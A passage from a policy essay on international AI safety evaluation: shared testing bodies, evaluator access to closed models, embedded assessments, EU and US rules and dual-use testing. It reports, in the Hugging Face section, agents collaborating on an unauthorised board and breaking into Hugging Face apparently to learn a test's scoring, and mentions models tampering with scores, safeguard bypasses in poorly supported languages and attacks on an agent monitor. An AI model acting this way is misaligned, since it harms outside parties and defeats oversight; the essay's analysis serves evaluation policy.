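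A testing body with 2,000 of the same superchips and 300 staff would be far cheaper. On Juijn and colleagues' assumptions, it would cost about €240 million a year, a sixth of what CERN spends. If CERN's members divided the cost, Germany would pay €49 million, the UK €36 million and Estonia €0.4 million. The UK already spends about twice its share on its own institute. At this scale, a few willing governments could start without the rest, much like the four countries in the example, but they would still have to give up some control over what the shared body tests.

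### What poorer countries are offered

Poorer countries could afford the fees for a body of that size. If every country paid in proportion to national income, Barbados would owe roughly €16,000 a year. It would have more trouble finding the staff and computers to make use of its membership. Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's computing capacity, and about 74 per cent of Kenya's research funding comes from abroad, according to The Standard's *Inside the fight to reclaim Africa's data and knowledge*. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to a World Bank count cited in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

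The United Nations' main offer is a Global Fund on AI, which would pay for skills, data, affordable computing and what UN Secretary-General António Guterres called inclusive ecosystems in developing countries. He called for the fund in a speech in New Delhi in February 2026, *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*. He set the target at $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. He also announced that member states were forming a network to exchange knowledge about building AI capacity. By November the network had 27 centres of excellence in five regions, WAM (2026) reports.

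Guterres repeated his appeal for the fund at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held on 23 November 2026. The organisers had not planned to negotiate an agreement. Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a common framework for managing AI risks that would include independent evaluation of powerful models and reports of serious incidents. Before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technology, had described this framework as neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Global Issues.

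Participants at Bridgetown also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing through regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's final statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

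Regional pools make sense because a small country rarely needs many chips all year. If the fund spent $1 billion of its $3 billion on machines, it would get about 7,000 superchips, with their buildings and connections, at the prices Juijn and colleagues assume. That is 1,400 for each of five regions, or about 54 for each of 130 developing countries. A university team that needed 500 superchips for a month could borrow them from a regional pool, and others in the region could use them for the rest of the year.

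Shared pools of chips would suffer less from free riding than a publisher of test results, since their operators can record who uses each chip and charge or ration accordingly. It would be harder to decide which country hosts the chips, and so controls the site and its electricity, and in what order members use them. After the opening, donors would still have to pay for electricity and technicians, and replace the chips within a few years.

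None of this has firm funding yet. The Berliner Zeitung describes the Call to Action as a political appeal without fixed financial commitments. The fund is seeking initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the statement names no donors. The GPU pools are also only a proposal, with no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Governments have been more willing to sign appeals than to pay for the fund. In the months before the summit, 32 states and the European Commission signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models.

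Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the summit that if an AI laboratory's agent hacks a bank in Barbados, the laboratory should pay. She also wants the power to switch a system off to be a condition of buying it. However, compensation after an attack would not pay for training testers. A country of fewer than 300,000 people also has little bargaining power over a company's terms of sale, though a group of countries that bought together would have more.

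### Building capacity without frontier models

In a brief published days before Bridgetown, the UN Scientific Panel argued that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel describes three routes: using existing systems, running or adapting open models, and building new ones. It says a government should choose a route based on the problem it wants to solve and the resources it has. The panel also notes that the economic gains from frontier models remain uncertain, while countries can gain expertise from narrower systems made for one task. Such systems have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network (UNIN).

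The panel considers data the best investment for many countries, because several projects can reuse the same data and little money currently goes into it. A team could collect texts and recordings in a local language, rent some computing and adapt an open-weight model at modest cost. If a better model appeared a year later, the team could adapt it with the same data. Chips bought with the same money would lose much of their value in that time.

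Local data matters for safety too. UNIN reports that users can also get around safeguards more easily in some of the languages that models handle badly. Passing a safety test in English may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in a Caribbean creole. The panel recommends test sets developed with native speakers. Gill told Goldberg in an interview, *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that AI creates risks wherever people deploy it without safeguards or an understanding of the local context, not only at the frontier.

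These test sets don't fit the usual account of free riding, because a test in a Caribbean creole is worth little to Germany, and Germany isn't avoiding its share of the cost if it doesn't pay. The people who would benefit most have little money, which is a better argument for grants than for membership fees. The sums need not be large. If ten speakers earning $20,000 a year could build a good test set in one year, sets for 1,000 languages would cost $200 million, or a fifteenth of the proposed fund.

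The panel's advice also has a limit, which the panel recognises in its July report for the United Nations when it describes the AI divide as a matter of influence over development as well as access. A country that adapts an open-weight model depends on a company, probably an American or Chinese one, to keep publishing good models. It can test the copy it has downloaded, but those tests reveal little about the closed frontier models that its banks and ministries may also be using. Local test sets are useful for closed models only if the companies let someone run them.

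## Access to the models and data that companies hold

Companies decide whether outsiders may test a closed model. They can also grant deeper access, such as a version without safeguards, permission to retrain the model or examine its internals, and the records of its training. Most outside testers get only permission to run tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on third-party assessment, reports that access is often limited to an API and depends on the developer's discretion.

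### What each level of access reveals

With black-box access, a researcher can prove that a model is able to do something, because a single success is enough. It is much harder to prove that a model never does something. If the model breaks its instructions in a fraction p of runs, then

chance of seeing no violation in n runs = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of a violation in any one run is 1 in 1,000, a team that does 1,000 runs has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. Bringing that chance down to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 runs, which would cost $15,000 for a single task at $5 per run. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits on how fast customers may send requests can make so many runs impractical. Some testers can also read the chain of thought, the intermediate text a reasoning model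 produces before its answer. This helps them tell a model that can't do a task from one that refuses, although the text may leave out part of what led to the answer.

Safeguards interfere with tests for dangerous knowledge, because a researcher who asks about a pathogen and gets a refusal learns little about what the model knows. Companies can give testers a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, and switch off the filters. Testers who compare this version with the safeguarded one can estimate how much protection the safeguards add. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with some external safeguards relaxed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Even a helpful-only model may perform below its real ability, though, and its outputs alone may not reveal that.

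Fine-tuning, which means retraining a model on a small set of examples, can bring out abilities that prompting cannot. If a model answers 20 per cent of the questions in a biology test correctly, and 60 per cent after fine-tuning on a few hundred other questions in the same format, it probably had most of the knowledge already. But if the examples contained the test answers, the researcher has merely taught them to the model. Researchers can also use fine-tuning to find out how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards. They learn less from it about ordinary behaviour, because the public uses the original model.

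White-box access lets researchers inspect a model's weights and internal activity. Even seeing only the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word lets a researcher find a 1-in-1,000 answer with one query instead of thousands. This works for short answers but hardly for an agent that takes hundreds of steps. With full access, researchers can alter the model's internal activity to test what causes its behaviour. According to Charnock and colleagues, attacks on a model's safeguards are also more effective with access to its internal activity than with queries alone. Researchers still understand only part of what they see inside a large model, and they can't tell from the weights how it came to behave as it does.

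Researchers need training records to find out why a model misbehaves. These include the data, the rules for rewarding good outputs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. With them, a researcher could check whether training had rewarded an agent for tampering with its own score. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, wants investigators to be able to search training data for earlier cases of the same misbehaviour, The Decoder reports. Ideally, investigators would also retrain the model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Training records do not cover how people use the model after its release.

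The names for these levels vary, which can cause misunderstandings in negotiations. Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" for partial access to a model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records, but not its weights. A company could promise grey-box access and deliver something the researchers had not expected, so an agreement should list each item the company will provide.

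### How an access agreement works

Ordinary customers accept a company's terms of use, and the company can close their accounts. Outside assessors who want more access than customers get have to negotiate for it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, an American nonprofit research lab, gives the main terms of a six-week pilot at OpenAI that starts in early December 2026.

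OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team will get access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and their raw chains of thought. It may also read some of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception, and many transcripts of earlier runs. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it, and Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. OpenAI covers the computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce.

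Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that an internal-only model deceived its users, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but not the public or a foreign government.

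Six weeks is long by past standards. Apollo Research, a British evaluation organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a week, a team can run tests it already has, but it has little time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Companies have a reason to keep testing short, because longer testing takes up their staff's time and may delay a release.

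OpenAI is not obliged to extend the arrangement. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, with no outside arbiter. Governments can also stop access that a company is willing to give, as the United States did when it blocked early access for the UK institute.

### Why companies refuse

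Companies' most obvious worry is theft. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters fit on one hard drive, and a developer cannot get them back once someone has copied them. Secure remote access removes much of this risk by keeping the weights on the company's machines, while researchers send queries or analyses and receive only the results. Some risk remains because, as Charnock and colleagues note, researchers can work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it returns.

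Researchers also need to hide their test questions from the company, which could otherwise train its next model on them. A secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that its owner cannot read, could in principle hide the tests from the company and the weights from the researchers. According to Charnock and colleagues, such tools are not yet efficient enough for large computations, and enclaves need all parties to be online at the same time. Ordinary remote access is therefore the realistic option for now, so researchers have to trust the company with their tests.

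Trade secrets are a harder problem because the information a company wants to protect is often what an evaluator needs to see. For example, the way a company rewards its model in training may give the company an advantage over competitors and also explain why the model cheats. Disputes over such information have led to redactions, according to a person familiar with the negotiations quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report. An evaluator who works with several companies might also carry know-how from one to another, even unintentionally.

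Competition law also makes companies more cautious. In the United States, competitors that exchange sensitive information can face an antitrust investigation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the possibility of an investigation can deter AI companies from sharing safety methods or incident reports, even if their fears turn out to be unfounded. It proposes official guidance and legal safe harbours. An outside evaluator can avoid some of this problem by collecting evidence from each company separately. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how it did this in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial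 control.

Companies also have reason to fear that a researcher's findings will help someone sue them. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that expects such a case will be cautious about letting outsiders read its incident files.

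Researchers who attack a model in breach of its terms of use may lose their accounts or, in the worst case, be sued under anti-hacking laws. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for AI research, in which companies would promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Computer security offers a partial precedent. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law, although this policy doesn't bind companies or foreign prosecutors.

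A safe harbour does not give researchers deeper access than customers have. But it would require little from companies, and it would help the researchers they are least likely to invite in, including most researchers in countries without an AI company.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, so the weights and documents don't have to leave. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to such evaluators in September 2026. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this and offer "employee-level" access. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment.

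On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that develops tools for studying models' internal activity. The table compares five of the arrangements, using the accounts from Transluce and NDTV and the terms that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

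| Arrangement | Size or length | What the evaluators can see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal systems, much like the company's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not given | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
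| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Not given | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Not given |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected evaluations | Redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |

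METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to what the companies promised. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, and that the company likens the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, because Anthropic can ask METR to leave, which a bank cannot do with its inspectors.

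OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR reporting carried by HeadTopics in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved for interviews contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything of substance. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under these rules, an employee with serious worries may well decide to say nothing.

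OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. This is a fair reply for a programme a few weeks old, and Anthropic's other evaluators also have limited access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company under investigation should not decide what investigators see or give each different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published agreements support much of the criticism.

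Another weakness is that some evaluators have financial ties to the companies they assess. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, although companies supply it with access and tokens. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

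It is too early to judge the results of the new access. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's latest risk report, but it had been writing such reviews for a year, so they are weak evidence of what the new access adds. An exercise at OpenAI is better evidence that access is useful. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

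Embedding suits small teams that a company already trusts. Governments such as Kenya's or Indonesia's would have to rely on the conclusions of a few American and British organisations that the companies chose, without being able to check the evidence. An international institute could instead fill these posts with staff rotating in from many countries. But the companies would have to accept people they had not picked, and so far they have chosen the researchers themselves.

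### What conversation logs could show and who may have them

Even METR cannot see Anthropic's customer data. Researchers could use conversation logs to learn what they cannot learn from tests, including whether models behave the same way in real use, which harmful requests succeed, and how often people rely on bad medical advice. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI identified these cases with its own classifier, and outsiders cannot tell how many it missed or what the model replied.

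Privacy law makes companies cautious about sharing user data, with good reason. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person and gives extra protection to health, religion and political opinions, all of which people discuss with chatbots. Removing names is often not enough to hide users' identities. In 2006 the internet company AOL published 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters soon identified one woman from hers, even though search queries usually contain less detail than chat logs.

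The GDPR allows research on personal data, with safeguards. The company needs a legal basis for handing the data over, and researchers should receive no more than they need. For transfers outside the European Economic Area, either the European Commission must have recognised the other country's protection as adequate, or the parties need safeguards such as standard contractual clauses. An institute with staff in 20 countries would probably find it easier to keep the logs in one place and have researchers work on them there or remotely, taking away only statistics.

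Some researchers collect data without going through the companies. To build the WildChat dataset, researchers offered people free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations, and collected a million of them. People who know that strangers will read their chats may avoid their most sensitive problems, so such a dataset is weak evidence on those subjects. Courts can obtain larger datasets. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, a US court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The plaintiffs can use them only under a protective order.

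Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a general right of access for researchers. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters. They must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data, and they must disclose their funding. If the regulator approves, the platform has to provide non-public data for research on systemic risks in the EU or on measures against them. Detailed rules for this procedure took effect in October 2025. Article 40 also requires platforms to let qualified researchers study publicly accessible data, and the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly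 for failing to do so.

Article 40 is most useful for studying AI that is part of a designated service, such as Grok on X or the generated summaries in Google Search. Researchers could, for instance, request data to study how often the summaries gave wrong information about an election. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function in 2025, far above the threshold for designation, but the duties begin only when the Commission designates a service. Even after designation, Article 40 would not give researchers model weights, unreleased models or the records of AI agents working inside a company. A platform can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

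### The Hugging Face investigation

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of outsiders examining an AI company's records after an incident. OpenAI was running its agents through a computer-security test. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and some 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They were apparently trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

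OpenAI held the fullest records of the Hugging Face incident. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to check its main findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, to investigate. They worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for six days. The company had initially allowed them two, Mother Jones reports. On 26 August, they published their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), and OpenAI published its own 37-page report.

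OpenAI set the subject of the outside review as well as its schedule. The outside team studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, while OpenAI alone covered the full course of events. Fortune says the company limited the review to 7–13 July, but Wijk and colleagues give a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. They also state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring about the text of the report, but it doesn't cover any records that OpenAI did not show them.

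The team also had too little time to read the records it did get. Reading only the messages on the board, for eight hours a day over the six days, the three of them would have had about seven seconds for each message. So they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. In addition, 7 per cent of the transcripts the team examined were spoofed.

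Nobody else can repeat the investigation without OpenAI's permission, because the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Other researchers cannot run it to see whether it would do the same again. METR's standard for a thorough inquiry includes running all the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. Six days could not have been enough for all of that. METR accepts narrower first investigations because they give the public basic facts sooner, and by that measure this one was valuable because it gave the public an account of the agents' behaviour that OpenAI did not write.

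### What the EU can demand by law

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, examine general-purpose models that companies place on the EU market without the company's consent. The Commission can demand documents. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

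On paper, the Commission's power to request information covers some material that even METR cannot see at Anthropic, such as a model's architecture. But an official who requests source code may not know which file to ask for, whereas an evaluator inside the company can ask an engineer. Only the Commission can use this power, which excludes outside researchers. Other governments have no right to the results, and the Commission must protect the trade secrets it learns.

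The AI Act would probably not have given outsiders access to the records of the Hugging Face attack either. It exempts research and testing on a model before the company places it on the market, and OpenAI's prototype was not on the market. METR's agreements do cover internal models, but they are voluntary, so for now outsiders can see the newest systems only if the companies let them.

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories are expected to give independent testers "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels. Black-box access with little information might be enough for a minor update, partial access to the internals would suit a large gain in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information would suit a model far more capable than any before it. Their interpretation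 isn't binding, so a company could argue that a few days of API access are appropriate, and the Commission would have to show why they aren't.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers who lack access to a closed model can download an open one, fine-tune it and study its internals without asking permission. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, which is close enough for much safety research. A method for detecting whether a model has recognised a test, for example, probably won't depend on four months of progress, and an academic study often takes longer than that. Teams in different countries can also work on the same version of an open model and check each other's results, which is rarely possible with a closed model that its developer may change or withdraw.

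The lag matters far more when someone has to decide about a particular release. Suppose a closed model can break into a common type of bank server. If the best open model reaches that level four months later and a team needs two months to test it, governments learn of the danger six months after the closed model's release. That is too late to inform the decision about releasing that model, though the result would be useful for the next one. Epoch AI's estimate also compares only released models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model that matches it four months after release is seven months behind the company's own staff.

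Findings from an open model may not hold for a closed one, even at the same level of ability, because the two may have been trained differently and one may cheat on tests where the other does not. Studying an open model also leaves out the closed model's filters, monitoring and user logs. Most open-weight developers don't release their training data, so researchers can see everything inside a model and still not know where a behaviour came from. A few nonprofit projects, such as the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, publish the data too, but their models are further behind the frontier.

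A shared institute could therefore do most of its basic research on open-weight models and save its bargaining power for work that requires a closed model. This work is mainly testing before release, investigating incidents and checking a company's claims about its own safeguards.

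## What governments do not allow to cross borders

A company that agrees to outside testing may still need its government's consent. The company worries mostly about theft, lawsuits and lost sales. Its government also has to consider whether a foreign tester, or a spy who steals from the tester, could use the model to attack the country's networks. In 2026 the United States restricted foreign access to new American models at least twice, and in September the restrictions affected the UK AI Security Institute.

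### The American block on early testing in Britain

The US government imposed the first restriction in June, days after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5. It prohibited foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and another new model, Fable 5, saying it had learned of a way around the safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Anthropic then suspended both models worldwide. The British government asked for an exemption, which Washington would probably refuse, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

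Access returned after weeks of negotiations, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The article adds that companies would need government approval for their lists of early-access partners from then on, although a White House official called participation voluntary. Also in June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and another White House office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a release.

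The National Cyber Director's office also made the request affecting the UK institute. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A Reuters report the same day, carried in CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, repeats Politico's account without adding a source. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House did not comment, so the stated reason comes from an unnamed US official who spoke to Politico.

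That official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official as saying that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The reasoning makes sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, since whoever has it first can repair or exploit them. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, and they need time to repair it too. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, made a similar objection to the June ban, arguing that allies should be using these models for cyber defence (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, The Irish Times, 2026).

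The block's start date is unclear. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says access returned after 17 days, counting from Politico's report to the report that the block had ended. The request probably predates Politico's report. By 9 September, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK institute test it, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The Financial Times called this the first time a major model had bypassed the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If the US official was right about "every" new model, the policy may go back to June.

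Mythos 5.1 is the only model that press reports identify as withheld. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. US agencies may have finished reviewing Astra by then, or the request may not have covered it. Even a one-week American review might use up all the time the institute gets to test a model before its release.

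The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the United States had reversed its decision, and the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the restored access the next day. Trump's spokespeople and the two companies did not respond when Reuters asked about the reversal, according to *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* (The Business Times). Neither side gave terms, so it is unclear whether US agencies still test first, or whether Britain promised anything in return. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* (NDTV Profit) reports that when Narayan was asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The reversal only permits companies to share their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal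 power to make them do so.

### Chips, people and secret results

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 to keep its lead in AI. It now allows some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a shared computing centre with a Chinese partner would probably need an American licence wherever it stood. Using Chinese chips might not solve the problem, since the US Commerce Department warned in 2025 that using certain Huawei AI chips could breach its export rules.

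US export rules also apply inside the United States, where showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country. Published research is exempt, so a Chinese student in California can read any published paper on AI testing, but a chip company may need a licence to show her an unpublished design. In 2020 the United States also began refusing visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to organisations that support China's military. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States.

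These limits have not stopped ordinary academic work. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and that in 2017 China overtook the UK as the main foreign partner in American AI safety papers. Their figures do not cover 2023 or later, so the pattern may have changed. Co-authors can work from their own countries with public material, but an international institute would want to send staff into companies. A ban based on nationality, like the one in June, could exclude a foreign evaluator who was already working at a company.

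Governments also keep test results secret. In August, the White House introduced a classified cybersecurity review for frontier models (*White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, Campus Technology, 2026). Only the participating companies know the framework's details, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of a model's most successful attacks would help criminals. But if the standard is secret too, a foreign government cannot tell what a model had to pass, and its own institute may waste its few days of testing repeating American tests.

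The secrecy is part of a wider change in how governments treat AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that officials now routinely call models "capabilities", and that some people talk about controlling their release rather than just phasing it. If governments come to see models mainly as military assets, they will probably share test results with intelligence partners before sharing them with a scientific body that has dozens of members.

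### Switzerland and the EU's strategic projects

Some projects exclude outsiders even though little in them is secret. Switzerland has much to offer a European AI project. Its Alps supercomputer in Lugano has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, about twice as many as Isambard-AI in Bristol. Swiss universities used Alps to train Apertus, an open-weight language model released in 2025.

Switzerland is not an EU member, and its access to EU research depends on its wider relations with the EU. In 2021 it broke off negotiations on a general agreement after disputes over wages, immigration and the role of the EU's court. The Commission then denied it full participation in the Horizon Europe research programme, and Switzerland lost its seat in the joint body that buys the EU's supercomputers. In November 2025 the two sides signed an agreement that restored Swiss participation in Horizon Europe,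 backdated to January of that year.

Switzerland could still be excluded from the largest AI projects. Horizon Europe's rules let the Commission limit a project to member states, or to member states and selected other countries, to protect the EU's strategic assets, autonomy or security. The Commission has used this power for some quantum and space research, and could do the same for the planned gigafactories or a joint frontier laboratory. Switzerland will also need new terms for the programmes that start in 2028.

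The EU has a fair argument for such limits, since it would be paying billions of euros to depend less on foreign suppliers. But Swiss scientists lost access because of a 2021 dispute that had nothing to do with research. CERN's own treaty protects its members from such exclusion. Switzerland remained a member of CERN throughout the dispute, as the UK did when it left the EU.

### When a test teaches the capability

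Dual-use research produces results that can be used to protect or to harm. Much of the testing for dangerous capabilities is dual-use because evaluators try to get a model to perform at its best, which is called elicitation. For example, a model might fail a hacking test with only plain instructions, but pass after the testers give it better tools and a good way to organise its work. Another government would need those details to confirm the finding, but anyone who has them could also use them to make the model better at hacking.

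Bucknall and colleagues give a harmless example of a technique that helps with both evaluating and developing models. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. The instruction is useful in evaluations, and some developers have since built it into their reasoning models. Bucknall and colleagues add that someone trying to develop a dangerous capability can use a good test of it to measure their progress.

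A test that the UK institute published on 1 December 2026 raises this problem on a larger scale. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that an AI agent has to break into. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network, so the result doesn't show that the models could break into a well-guarded company. However, the institute expects better supporting software or human guidance could improve the scores.

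Defenders benefit from knowing these results, but an attacker would learn more from the full records of the runs, in which the models devised new techniques. The simulated network is also sensitive. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A developer with a copy could have its own model attempt the break-in repeatedly and train it on the successful runs, which are easy to identify. At $168 each, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000.

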